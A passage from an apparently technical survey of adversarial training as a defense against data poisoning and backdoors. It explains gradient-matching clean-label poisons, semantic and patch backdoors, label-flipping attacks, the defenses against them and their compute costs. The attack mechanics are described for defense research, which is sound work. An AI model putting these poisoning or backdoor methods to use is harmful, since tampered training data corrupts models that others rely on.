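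PGD training at 4/255 and 8/255 did not remove these backdoors. The poisoned models assigned trigger images to the chosen class about as reliably as they classified ordinary images, and their clean accuracy matched that of unpoisoned models. This is expected, because no small change turns a flower into a truck. The inner search therefore cannot remove the trigger, and the network learns the flowers as it would any other examples of the class. Composite training would probably fail for the same reason, since slightly warping the image also leaves the flower recognizable.

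Semantic backdoors are hard to plant by publishing poisoned data because the added images are plainly out of place. Berta and colleagues instead assume that a company that trains models for customers inserts the backdoor on purpose.

### Removing and detecting backdoors after training

Weng and colleagues found that PGD training made their patch more effective but also made the backdoor easier to remove afterwards. They used neural cleansing, which searches a trained model for a small pattern that makes the model assign images to one class. The method then trains the model further on images that carry this pattern, with labels from all classes, until the model ignores it.

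Neural cleansing normally struggles with complicated triggers. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success of a complex watermark from 99.7% to 39.3% in a network with standard training, but from 92.7% to 1.2% in one trained with PGD. On ImageNet, the watermark's success fell to 39.8% with standard training and 4.0% with PGD. The network trained with PGD relies on the trigger as a clear visual feature, which may be why neural cleansing can recover it more accurately. However, the networks with standard training had dirty-label poisons and those trained with PGD had clean-label ones, so some of the difference may come from the labels.

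Methods that filter the training data did worse. Activation clustering sorts the images of a class by how a network responds to them and removes the suspicious group. On the clean-label CIFAR-10 poison, only 48.2% of the images it removed were poisoned when half of the target class had been altered, and 9.6% when a tenth had been. Removing images of that class at random would have done about as well. After filtering, the patch still succeeded 97.5% of the time in the network trained with PGD.

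Berta and colleagues found that PGD training can also help detect poisoned models. Their method compares a suspect model's outputs on ordinary test images with those of reference models, half of them clean and half poisoned. It classified 26 of 28 CIFAR-10 models correctly after standard training and all 28 after PGD training at either budget. On Imagenette, it classified 26 correctly after standard training, 28 after PGD training with a budget of 4/255, and 26 with a budget of 8/255. The tester needs the clean training data and must train the reference models, so the method suits a customer checking a training service better than a developer whose only data may be poisoned.

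PGD training doesn't help every detector. K-Arm searches for small triggers, much as neural cleansing does, but a semantic backdoor has none. It correctly identified 19 of the 28 CIFAR-10 models after standard training, but only 14 and 13 after PGD training at the two budgets, which is no better than guessing.

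## Training on simulated poisons instead of adversarial examples

PGD training prepares a model for altered inputs, but in targeted poisoning the image that the model mislabels is unaltered. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* therefore replaces the inner search of adversarial training with a short poisoning attack on each batch, a defense called adversarial poisoning. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of a strong targeted attack from 90% to 0% in 20 trials and lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%. Training on that one attack also protected against several others that slightly change whole images. Small patches were harder to defend against, and training on patches of random noise did little against a logo patch.

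### Gradient matching

The simplest way to make a model call a certain dog a frog is to add the dog's photograph to the training set labeled "frog". A clean-label attacker can't mislabel images, but *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gets much the same effect by altering some real frog pictures until their gradient points in nearly the same direction as the mislabeled dog's. Training changes a model only through gradients, so each step that helps the model recognize those frogs also moves it toward calling the dog a frog.

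Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss on a dog photograph labeled "frog" has the gradient (3, 4). An ordinary frog picture has the gradient (4, −3). The dot product of the two gradients is 3·4 − 4·3 = 0, so a small training step on the frog picture barely changes the loss on the dog photograph. If the attacker alters the frog picture until its gradient is (4, 3), the dot product becomes 3·4 + 4·3 = 24. A training step of size 0.01 on the altered picture then lowers the loss on the dog photograph by about 0.24, which moves the model toward classifying the dog as a frog.

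The attack maximizes the cosine similarity between the two gradients:

```
similarity = (g_target · g_poison) / (|g_target| · |g_poison|)
```

Here g_poison is the summed gradient of all the altered pictures. In the example, the similarity rises from 0 to 24/25 = 0.96. Dividing by the lengths makes the similarity depend only on direction, which helps because gradient sizes vary greatly during training. The attacker finds the pixel changes with projected gradient steps, as in PGD.

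Gradient matching is a shortcut for a problem with two levels:

```
min over δ_p of   L(θ(δ_p), x_t, y_false)

where θ(δ_p) minimizes the training loss on the poisoned data
```

The attacker chooses the perturbations δ_p to make the model give the target x_t the label y_false. Because the parameters θ result from training on the perturbed data, testing any one δ_p exactly would require training a whole network. MetaPoison, an earlier attack, approximates this test by following 24 networks through a few training steps. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data. Gradient matching needs one trained network and roughly the time of a single pass, which makes it fast enough to imitate during training.

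### A poisoning attack inside every batch

If the defender knew which dog the attacker had chosen, they could compute the poison themselves and subtract it. They don't know, so adversarial poisoning uses other training images as stand-ins for the target. The training loop is as follows:

```
choose a split probability s

for each batch of images x with labels y:
    put each image in the poison group with probability s,
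        and otherwise in the target group
    choose a false label for the target group
    repeat 5 times:
        change the poison group so that training on it would
            push the target group toward the false label
        clip the changes to the budget
    join the two groups, with all their original labels
    update θ to lower the loss on the joined batch
```

The poison group represents the tampered training data, and the target group represents the test images the attacker wants the model to mislabel. With a batch of 128 images and s = 0.75, the poison group contains 96 images on average and the target group contains 32.

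The false label is the most common label in the poison group. If that is "frog", the simulated attack pushes the model to classify all the targets as frogs. This copies real attackers, who alter pictures from the class they want the model to assign to the target. Random false labels would work less well because the gradients of the different targets would largely cancel.

The false label is used only to choose how to alter the images. The model update uses each image's original label from the data. Training on the altered images pushes the model toward mislabeling the targets, while training on the targets with their original labels counteracts this. To do well on both groups, the model has to learn parameters for which slight changes to some images have little effect on how it labels others.

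Geiping and colleagues ran their attack for 250 steps, and the defense runs it for five. A real attacker has to craft the poison on a surrogate and hope it works on a network trained later from a different random start. The defender has the actual network in its current state and needs poison only for the next update, so fewer steps are enough. Using five steps is also a compromise to limit training time. Forty passes through CIFAR-10 take about 15,600 batches, or 78,000 attack steps at five per batch and 3.9 million at 250. Even with five steps, training took 4 hours and 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes.

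The inner step can use any other poisoning attack in place of gradient matching. The workshop version of *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* shows that ordinary adversarial training is a special case, in which the "attack" raises each image's own loss. Mixup is another special case, in which the simulated attacker faintly superimposes the target on the training images.

### Protection against other attacks

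The researchers tested the defense with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, usually with 1% of the training images altered by up to 16/255. Each of the 20 trials used a different target and a newly trained model. The defender trained the network from scratch in some tests and started from a pretrained network in others, retraining either all of its layers (fine-tuning) or only the last one (transfer).

Most of the attackers knew about the defense. When the defender trained from scratch, the attacker first trained a surrogate with the same defense and settings. In the fine-tuning and transfer tests, the attacker had access to the defended pretrained network.

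Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope are feature-collision attacks, which alter training images until the network's features for them resemble the target's. The hidden-trigger backdoor instead makes the features resemble those of images that carry a patch, so no patch is visible in the training data. The table gives attack success rates. In the fourth column, the defender simulated the same method the attacker used. In the last column, the defender simulated gradient matching regardless of the attack.

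| Attack | Setting | No defense | Training on the same attack | Training on gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 100.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Poison Frogs | Transfer | 100.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient matching (distance version) | Transfer | 95.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
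| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Transfer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Training on gradient-matching poisons reduced the success rate of every attack to 10% or less, including feature-collision attacks and MetaPoison, which work differently from gradient matching. The researchers compare this with the finding of Mądry and colleagues that training on the strongest evasion attack also protects against weaker ones.

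Against three of the attacks, training on gradient matching even seems to work better than training on the attack itself. With Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs in the transfer setting, however, the difference is two or three trials out of 20 and may be chance. The result for the hidden-trigger backdoor is more reliable because each trial tested 1,000 patched images. Its standard errors are 6.8 points for training on the same attack and 0.8 for training on gradient matching.

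The zeros are also uncertain, since an attack that succeeds 14% of the time would still fail in all 20 trials about 5% of the time. The MetaPoison figures come from only ten ready-made poisoned datasets, so 10% means one success, and nobody had adapted those datasets to the defense.

These attacks all keep the labels, change many pixels slightly, and are designed to make training images imitate a mislabeled target. The results are therefore weak evidence about other kinds of attack, and protection varied even among these. Convex Polytope, a predecessor of Bullseye Polytope, still succeeded 40% of the time against the defense, down from 90% without it, in a setting the researchers chose so that the attack would work.

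Plots of the networks' features suggest how the defense works. In an undefended network, the altered images gather around the target and cause the network to assign it to their class. In the defended network, they no longer gather there. If some do come close to the target, the network assigns them to the target's true class despite their labels, much as it would with mislabeled images. The plots show individual examples, so they don't establish how common this mechanism is.

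The defense depends heavily on s, the share of each batch that goes into the poison group. Against Bullseye Polytope in the transfer setting, attack success was 90% at s = 0.25, 70% at s = 0.5 and 10% at s = 0.75, while clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 88.6%. PGD training also nearly stopped this attack, but it reduced accuracy much more. Two methods that filter out suspicious images did better than either, with no successful attacks and over 91% accuracy, although the researchers had set the filters up with the number of poisons to expect.

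Some of the protection stays in the network after training with the defense ends. When the researchers trained a network with adversarial poisoning and then retrained its last layer on poisoned data without the defense, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 20% of the time. A company could therefore release a defended network that gives some protection to customers who retrain it without the defense.

### More poison and later tests

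Protection weakens as the attacker poisons more of the data. In tests with gradient matching on networks trained from scratch, the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 10% of CIFAR-10. At 10%, the attacker has altered all 5,000 images of a class to change how the network labels one photograph. Attack success grew roughly with the logarithm of the share, so it rose about as much from 1% to 2% as from 5% to 10%. The defense still lowered attack success at 10%. Filters have more trouble at that share because they can't pick out the poisoned images of a class when every image in it is poisoned.

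Two papers proposing faster defenses later retested adversarial poisoning against gradient matching. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) used 100 poisoned datasets published by the attack's designers, and 20 more with a larger perturbation budget. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) trained for twice as long. The table gives attack success, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

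| Test | No defense | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: 100 datasets, 8/255, 40 passes | 25% (92.5%) | 4% (91.5%) | 1% (90.7%) | 0% (88.0%) |
| Yang and colleagues: 20 datasets, 16/255, 40 passes | 90% (92.0%) | 35% (91.2%) | 10% (90.6%) | 0% (88.0%) |
| Liu and colleagues: 20 datasets, 16/255, 80 passes | 75% (93.5%) | 15% (93.3%) | 10% (92.8%) | 0% (91.3%) |

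At s = 0.75, the attack failed on every dataset in all three tests. The first row is the strongest evidence, since 100 consecutive failures make a true success rate above 3% unlikely. That row also shows that a defender who expects only small perturbations can use s = 0.5 and keep nearly three more points of accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also tested ordinary adversarial training, and the attack still succeeded 60% of the time. The model's clean accuracy was 92.0%, which suggests that the perturbations used in training were small, so larger ones might have stopped more attacks. Adversarial poisoning at s = 0.5 gave higher clean accuracy and a lower attack success rate.

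Yang and colleagues also ran tests on ten datasets made from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Adversarial poisoning at s = 0.5 cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 40% to 0%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 61.8% to 53.5% and took seven hours instead of one. They considered adversarial poisoning too slow for the standard 200 passes through CIFAR-10. Gradient matching is more dangerous in those longer runs. Without a defense, it succeeded 45% of the time after 200 passes, compared with 25% after 40.

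Both groups' own defenses matched the protection of adversarial poisoning in much less time. EPIC, from Yang and colleagues, repeatedly drops training images whose gradients resemble those of no other image in their class. On Tiny ImageNet it also stopped every attack, with 57.5% accuracy and almost no extra time. The defense from Liu and colleagues finds the largest change to each image that leaves the model's output nearly the same. It does this once per image, then trains on the images with this change and fresh random noise added. In the 80-pass test, its best version stopped every attack with 91.5% accuracy in 37 minutes. Adversarial poisoning took four and a half hours to provide the same protection, with 91.3% accuracy.

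Neither group broke adversarial poisoning, but neither designed a new attack against it. On CIFAR-10, they tested the defense with gradient matching, the same attack it uses in training. The strongest adaptive test is still the original one, in which the attacker trained a surrogate with the same defense. The original researchers also tried running the simulated attack while crafting the poison, but the extra perturbations made the poison harder to optimize and less effective. A different adaptive attack might succeed, much as EntF later defeated PGD training at equal budgets.

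### Patches

For backdoor patches, the defender has to simulate a trigger as well as a poison. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* tests this with a 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The patch was either random black, white and colored noise or a shrunken Firefox logo.

The researchers simulated these attacks in four ways. First, they pasted patches of random noise at random places in the images. Each patch went on images from two classes, so it could not indicate either one. Second, they repeated this with larger patches. Third, they used five gradient steps to search for the worst patch content, with gradient matching as the objective. Fourth, they used CutMix, an existing technique that pastes in pieces of other training images and mixes the labels in proportion. If a quarter of a dog photograph is replaced with part of a cat, the label becomes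 three-quarters dog and one-quarter cat.

| Simulated patches | Noise trigger: attack success | Logo trigger: attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 92% | 17 minutes |
| Noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92% | 20 minutes |
| Large noise | 33.9% | 54.5% | 89% | 20 minutes |
| Optimized | 62.7% | 79.9% | 92% | About 6 hours |
| Pieces of other images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91% | 17 minutes |

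Training on noise patches more than halved the success of the noise trigger but helped much less against the logo. The two triggers had the same size and position and differed only in content, so this is the clearest evidence so far that adversarial training protects mainly against the patterns it was trained on. Pieces of other images contain edges, colors and shapes like those of a logo, which probably explains why training on them worked against both triggers. These pieces were also larger than most of the noise patches and came with mixed labels, so their content may not be the only reason.

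Training with optimized patches took about 20 times as long as ordinary training, had no effect on the logo trigger, and lowered the noise trigger's success rate by less than the standard error of 12 points. The researchers suggest that gradient matching may be the wrong objective for patches, or that the search should also have optimized the patch's shape and position. A more intensive search therefore does not make up for simulating the wrong kind of pattern. The best method in the table uses no search and is closer to ordinary data augmentation than to adversarial training.

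A quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Gao and colleagues' composite training reduced the success of patch backdoors much further in their own tests, but clean accuracy was about ten points lower. In the workshop version, simulated patches had cut the success of backdoor triggers from 87.4% to 12.9%, so results for patches vary considerably with the details of the trigger and the training.

### Flipped labels

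Training on simulated poisons can also address wrong labels, which PGD training's guarantee doesn't cover. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) proposes FLORAL, which flips labels during training and leaves the inputs unchanged.

FLORAL trains a support vector machine, or SVM, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. To label a new input, an SVM compares it with the training examples:

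```
answer = sign( λ₁·y₁·k(x, x₁) + λ₂·y₂·k(x, x₂) + ... + b )
```

Here k measures how similar two inputs are, each label y is +1 or −1, and b is a constant. The weight λ of a training example shows how much it influences the boundary between the classes. Most weights are usually zero. An attacker does the most damage by flipping the labels of examples with large weights, and FLORAL simulates this attacker:

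```
for each round:
    find the B training examples with the largest weights λ
    flip the labels of k of them, chosen at random
    take a gradient step on λ to lower the SVM's loss
        with the flipped labels
    return λ to the allowed region
```

Bal and colleagues describe this as a game in which the model is the leader and the attacker is the follower. The attacker sees the model's weights and then flips labels. The two have different objectives, since the attacker looks for influential examples instead of directly raising the model's loss. Flipping the labels that raise the loss most would mainly affect examples far from the boundary, which are easy to recognize as outliers. Bal and colleagues prove that the game converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one and the gradient steps are small.

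FLORAL uses projected gradient descent to update the model's weights rather than to attack its inputs. The projection step keeps each weight between zero and a fixed maximum and makes the total weights of the two classes equal. The attack uses only sorting and random selection.

Unlike adversarial poisoning, FLORAL updates the model on the false labels. With clean data, this teaches the model not to depend heavily on any single label. If the data is already poisoned, some of FLORAL's flips restore the correct label, because there are only two classes. On the synthetic Moon dataset, FLORAL reversed 25% to 35% of the attacker's flips.

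Moon consists of points in two crescent shapes, one for each class. The table gives accuracy on correctly labeled test points at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The plain SVM uses the same training procedure without the simulated attacks.

| Labels flipped by the attacker | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Neural network with PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 93.7% |
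| 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 85.3% |
| 15% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 87.1% |
| 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 85.3% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 65.5% |

FLORAL barely reduces performance on clean data and helps most when the attacker has flipped at least 15% of the labels. PGD training does badly at 25%, as expected of a method that treats the given labels as correct. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to PGD training because its perturbation budget of 8/255 is tiny for inputs that range from −2.5 to 2.5.

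Bal and colleagues applied FLORAL to features from RoBERTa, a language model, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. With 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL was 86.4% accurate, the plain SVM on the same features was 85.8% accurate, and RoBERTa alone was 77.2% accurate. Almost all of FLORAL's improvement over RoBERTa therefore came from using an SVM rather than from the simulated attacks.

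FLORAL did better at telling handwritten ones from sevens in MNIST. With 25% of the labels flipped, it reached 83.0%, compared with 74.1% for the plain SVM. In this test, the attacker chose which labels to flip by the same rule that FLORAL simulates. On Moon, Bal and colleagues also tried three attacks from earlier research. With 25% of the labels flipped, FLORAL beat the plain SVM against all three by one to ten points. But against an attack called alfa with 10% of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 90.2%, while a method that relabels examples to agree with their neighbors reached 95.4%.

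The defender must also choose how many labels the simulated attacker may flip. Small numbers worked best on clean data, because each false label makes learning harder, though larger ones worked better on heavily poisoned data. Bal and colleagues report the best of several settings for the Moon dataset. A defender who doesn't know how many labels are wrong would need a trusted test set to pick the best setting.

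## What regenerating adversarial examples costs

Adversarial training is slow because each adversarial example is computed for the model's current weights, and every update changes those weights, so the trainer has to keep generating new examples. Ten-step PGD runs each image through the network 11 times as often as standard training does. In one test, five-step PGD took about five times as long as ordinary training, and simulating a gradient-matching attack took 16 times as long. Examples made once and reused can be enough against a poison that the defender knows and can reproduce, but a model trained only on such examples may do worse than guessing on ordinary images.

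### Why examples go stale

The three-weight classifier from the first section had the weights (2, −3, 1). FGSM changed its input from (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.0), which lowered the score from 0.5 to −0.1 and flipped the answer. Suppose that later updates change the weights to (2, 1, −1). The scores are then

```
original input:            2·0.5 + 1·0.2 − 1·0.1 = 1.1
old adversarial example:   2·0.4 + 1·0.3 − 1·0.0 = 1.1
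new adversarial example:   2·0.4 + 1·0.1 − 1·0.2 = 0.7
```

The old example is now no harder than the original input. A single update to a real network changes the weights much less than this, so examples lose their effect gradually. But with batches of 128, one epoch (a pass through all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images) takes 391 updates, so an example saved from the previous epoch is hundreds of updates old when its image comes up again.

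### Counting the passes

In standard training, each image makes one forward and one backward pass through the network per epoch. Call this pair a network pass. PGD with K steps adds K network passes, one for each gradient, so the total is

```
network passes = images × epochs × (K + 1)
```

For 50,000 images and 100 epochs, standard training needs 5 million network passes and ten-step PGD needs 55 million.

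This simple count overstates the extra arithmetic, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the activations passed between layers. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients, so its backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. An attack step therefore takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, and a parameter update takes about as much as three. The last column of the table uses these figures.

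| Training | Network passes per image and epoch | Total for 100 epochs | Arithmetic relative to standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 5 million | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 10 million | 1.7 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 6 | 30 million | 4.3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 55 million | 7.7 |

By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, their ten-step adversarial training takes 27 forward passes per image, nine times the three in standard training. The total includes passes for both the original and the attacked image, because their loss, TRADES, compares the network's outputs for the two.

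Increasing the perturbation budget doesn't lengthen training if the number of steps stays the same. Training at 16/255 takes as long as training at 8/255, although it lowers accuracy more.

### Measured times

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) timed FGSM and PGD training under identical conditions, with 100 epochs each. On CIFAR-10, FGSM took 33 minutes and PGD took 116. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM took 2 hours and 15 minutes and PGD took almost 8 hours. PGD took about 3.5 times as long on both datasets. They don't state how many PGD steps they used in training, but the arithmetic above would give this ratio for about seven steps.

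*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* reports training times for defenses against Bullseye Polytope, a poisoning attack. The defender retrained only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network on data that contained the poisons. PGD training and adversarial poisoning (training on simulated poisons) each used five attack steps.

| Defense | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
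| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| PGD training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 minutes |
| PGD training, 16/255 | 5% | 59.0% | 43 minutes |
| Adversarial poisoning, s = 0.75 | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 minutes |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.9% | 3 hours 29 minutes |

Both kinds of adversarial training took about five times as long as training without a defense. Attack success differed between them by one trial out of 20, so adversarial poisoning is the better of the two because of its accuracy.

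The last three rows are filters, which remove or relabel suspicious images. The two that stopped the attack completely took less than ten minutes. Activation clustering took less time than training with no defense, probably because it left fewer images to train on. Deep k-NN, which compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbors, was slow and ineffective. The test favored filters because the researchers supplied the number of poisons and because so many poisoned images gathered around the target that they were easy to find.

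The simple count predicts a ratio of six for five attack steps, and the measured ratio for PGD training was 5.2. Training only the last layer probably raises the ratio, because ordinary training can then skip the backward pass through the earlier layers, while an attack has to go back through them to reach the pixels. PGD training could then need 11 times as much arithmetic as ordinary training. Loading images and applying random crops and flips probably lowers the ratio, because this work takes the same time in both runs. It seems to have taken a large share of the time, since retraining the last layer took half as long as training the whole network, although it should need only about a third of the arithmetic.

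The kind of attack affects training time even more than the number of steps does. When the defender retrained all layers instead, training took 17 minutes without a defense, 60 minutes with simulated Bullseye Polytope attacks and 4 hours and 20 minutes with simulated gradient matching. Both simulations used five steps, but training took 3.6 times as long with the first and 16 times as long with the second. A gradient-matching step takes far more computation because it computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights and then differentiates that gradient with respect to the pixels, while a Bullseye Polytope step needs only one ordinary gradient.

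### Making the examples once

If the trainer ran ten-step PGD once for each image and saved the results, the attack would take 500,000 network passes instead of 50 million. Training would then take little more computation than standard training. The saved CIFAR-10 images would take up about 150 megabytes.

However, training only on these saved images would be a serious mistake. They are adversarial examples computed against a fixed network and stored with their correct labels, which is how Fowl and colleagues made their poison. A network trained on that poison classified 6.3% of clean images correctly.

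In the two-Gaussian model, an attack on the standard classifier with a budget of 0.02 reverses the weak features. A new classifier trained only on the saved examples is then about 49% accurate on clean data, much like one trained on the reversed-feature poison. Regenerating the examples prevents this, because the attack changes direction when the weights do. Mixing the saved examples with an equal number of originals also helps, because the weak features then average out to zero. The classifier relies on the strong feature instead and is about 84% accurate.

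Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) used such a mixture in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial examples, generated sometimes from the network in training and sometimes from fixed, pre-trained networks. They could have computed the fixed networks' gradients in advance for the whole training set, but didn't. Their main aim was to stop the network from learning to weaken its own single-step attacks, a failure the next section covers.

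On ImageNet, they tested an Inception ResNet v2, a large image classifier, with attacks transferred from networks not used in training. Its error under the strongest of these attacks was 44.4% after standard training, 34.5% after training on its own single-step examples, and 27.0% after training on the mixture. But the network trained on the mixture had a higher error under single-step attacks computed directly against it, 26.0% instead of 21.4%, and it did not resist attacks with several steps.

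The slower learning can also offset the work saved by computing single-step gradients in advance. An Inception v3 needed 280 epochs with this method, about 50% more than the 187 needed by an earlier network trained on its own examples. That increase would more than cancel the saving. Smaller batches caused part of the delay, and the Inception ResNet v2 needed only 175 epochs, compared with about 160 for a baseline.

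Later results are also mixed. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) describes training on examples from other networks as helpful against transferred attacks but harmful against direct ones, because the model sees fewer examples computed against itself. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) compared a fixed set of adversaries with one that adjusts during training and found no clear winner against transferred attacks. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022), researchers trained only a classification layer, using PGD examples from a fixed surrogate. This raised accuracy on adversarial images from 7.7% to 66%.

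Poisoning usually resembles a transfer attack. The attacker computes the poison on a surrogate model before the defender's network exists, and can't change it once the defender has collected the data. An evasion attacker can wait for the finished model and target its particular weaknesses. Training on fixed adversarial examples should therefore work better against poisoning than against evasion, at least when the examples resemble the poison.

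Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, showed this with two public tools, Fawkes and LowKey. People used these tools to alter their photographs slightly before posting them, so that facial recognition systems trained on the altered photographs would later fail to identify the people in them. The researchers ran the tools once on public pictures of celebrities, then fine-tuned a face-recognition network on the original and altered versions to teach it that both showed the same person.

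Before this training, the network's error rate was 55% to 77% for people who had used the tools and 8% for people who had not. Afterwards, its error rate for users of the tools was no higher than for the average person. The training also protected the network against users whose pictures it had not seen in training. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues distinguish their method from adversarial training, in which the attack depends on the model. Here the attack is fixed, which makes the trainer's task much easier.

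The method works only if the trainer can run the attacker's tool or something very similar. Fawkes and LowKey had to be public for ordinary people to use them, but someone planting a backdoor has no reason to publish their tool. Against an unknown poison, the trainer can only save examples from an attack of their own choosing, and the mathematical guarantee no longer helps because it depends on the final model's highest loss near each image. A stale example can understate that loss, just as the old example above scored 1.1 when a new one scored 0.7.

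None of these studies compares saved and regenerated examples against the same poison. The evidence supports saving examples when the defender can reproduce the attack, but it doesn't show how much protection a defender who can't reproduce the attack would lose by saving examples.

### Paying again when something changes

A defender may have to run adversarial training more than once. Zhu and colleagues' results show that the right perturbation budget depends on the attack, and each budget needs its own training run. In the example above, trying four budgets with ten-step PGD takes 220 million network passes, 44 times as many as one run of standard training. The defender also needs trusted test images to tell which run worked best.

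New data cause the same problem. A company that keeps collecting photographs from the web may also collect new poisons. If it updates its model by ordinary training, the model has only the protection left from earlier adversarial training. In the earlier test of adversarial poisoning, only part of the protection survived retraining without the defense.

Reliable robustness generally requires new adversarial training for each task, but a large developer could do it once during pretraining and recover the cost by licensing the model. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) explores this approach with a simplified transformer that learns new classification tasks from examples in its input. The paper proves that adversarial pretraining makes this transformer as robust as possible on tasks it has not seen, whereas standard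 pretraining does not, even with unlimited data. The result concerns evasion and Gaussian data, so it doesn't show that a pretrained image model would resist poisoned data from a new task.

Defending against several kinds of perturbation multiplies the work within each run. Gao and colleagues' composite training runs two searches per image, one for pixel shifts and one for color changes. If each search took ten steps, an image would need 21 network passes per epoch, for a total of 105 million. A third kind of perturbation would raise the total to 155 million. Picking one kind at random for each batch avoids the extra passes, but the network then trains on each kind less often.

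Some simulated attacks take almost no extra computation because they don't depend on the model's weights and never need to be regenerated. Patches of random noise, for example, added only a few minutes to training. But they gave little protection against a logo trigger, so a defender who wants to cover many triggers needs a separate simulation for each broad type.

### Larger models and datasets

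Multiplying training compute matters more when standard training already takes a lot of it. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that compute requirements still limit adversarial training on large datasets. Its ImageNet experiments used three PGD steps instead of ten, but doubled the number of epochs to make sure training converged. By the simple count, this takes eight times as many network passes as a standard run of the original length, compared with 11 times as many for ten steps without the extra epochs.

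Many researchers avoid the full computation by starting from a model that has already been trained. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) trained two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to resist attacks on ImageNet. The smaller version took about 10 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and the larger took about six days on four, or about 576 processor-hours. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model with 20 billion parameters on a single machine with four H100 processors, using only two PGD steps to save time.

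In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model adversarially from the start. They estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times more compute. To reduce this, they used small images for most of the training. The model saw about 5.1 billion images at 112 by 112 pixels with two PGD steps, then far fewer at higher resolutions with three and four steps. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. By the simple count, this is about 18 billion network passes, roughly three times as many as without the attacks.

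The resulting model classified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly under attack at 4/255, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier model that had only been fine-tuned. It was also larger and trained on different data, so the early start doesn't account for the whole difference. But starting late carried its own risk, as a vision-language model built on an ordinary CLIP stopped working altogether when adversarial training was applied to it.

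Even on CIFAR-10, the most robust networks need a lot of data and computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million images, mostly drawn from a set of 300 million generated images, and reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The run took over 10²¹ floating-point operations, a few percent of what they estimate for training the language model Llama 7B.

Ordinary PGD training reaches only about 85% on clean images, so these accuracies show that extra data and computation can recover most of the accuracy that adversarial training usually loses. They also cut the error under AutoAttack to 26.3%, from 53.0% for the network in the section on theory, which would make the theorem's bound much tighter. But the generative models were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. A defender whose only images may be poisoned can't do the same, and a generator trained on those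 images might reproduce the poison.

Further gains soon require impractical amounts of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which predict performance from model size and the amount and quality of data. They estimate that human-level accuracy under attack would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. Accuracy would then level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer look like their original class even to people. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had already found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than standard training, in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*.

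Each attack step takes more compute on a larger model. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) gives 1.7 billion operations for one forward pass through a small WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, and 51.8 billion for a large one. At 27 forward passes per training image, the total per image is 46 billion operations for the small network and 1.4 trillion for the large one. The same paper models accuracy under AutoAttack as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute. In this model, each additional point of accuracy multiplies the compute by the same factor.

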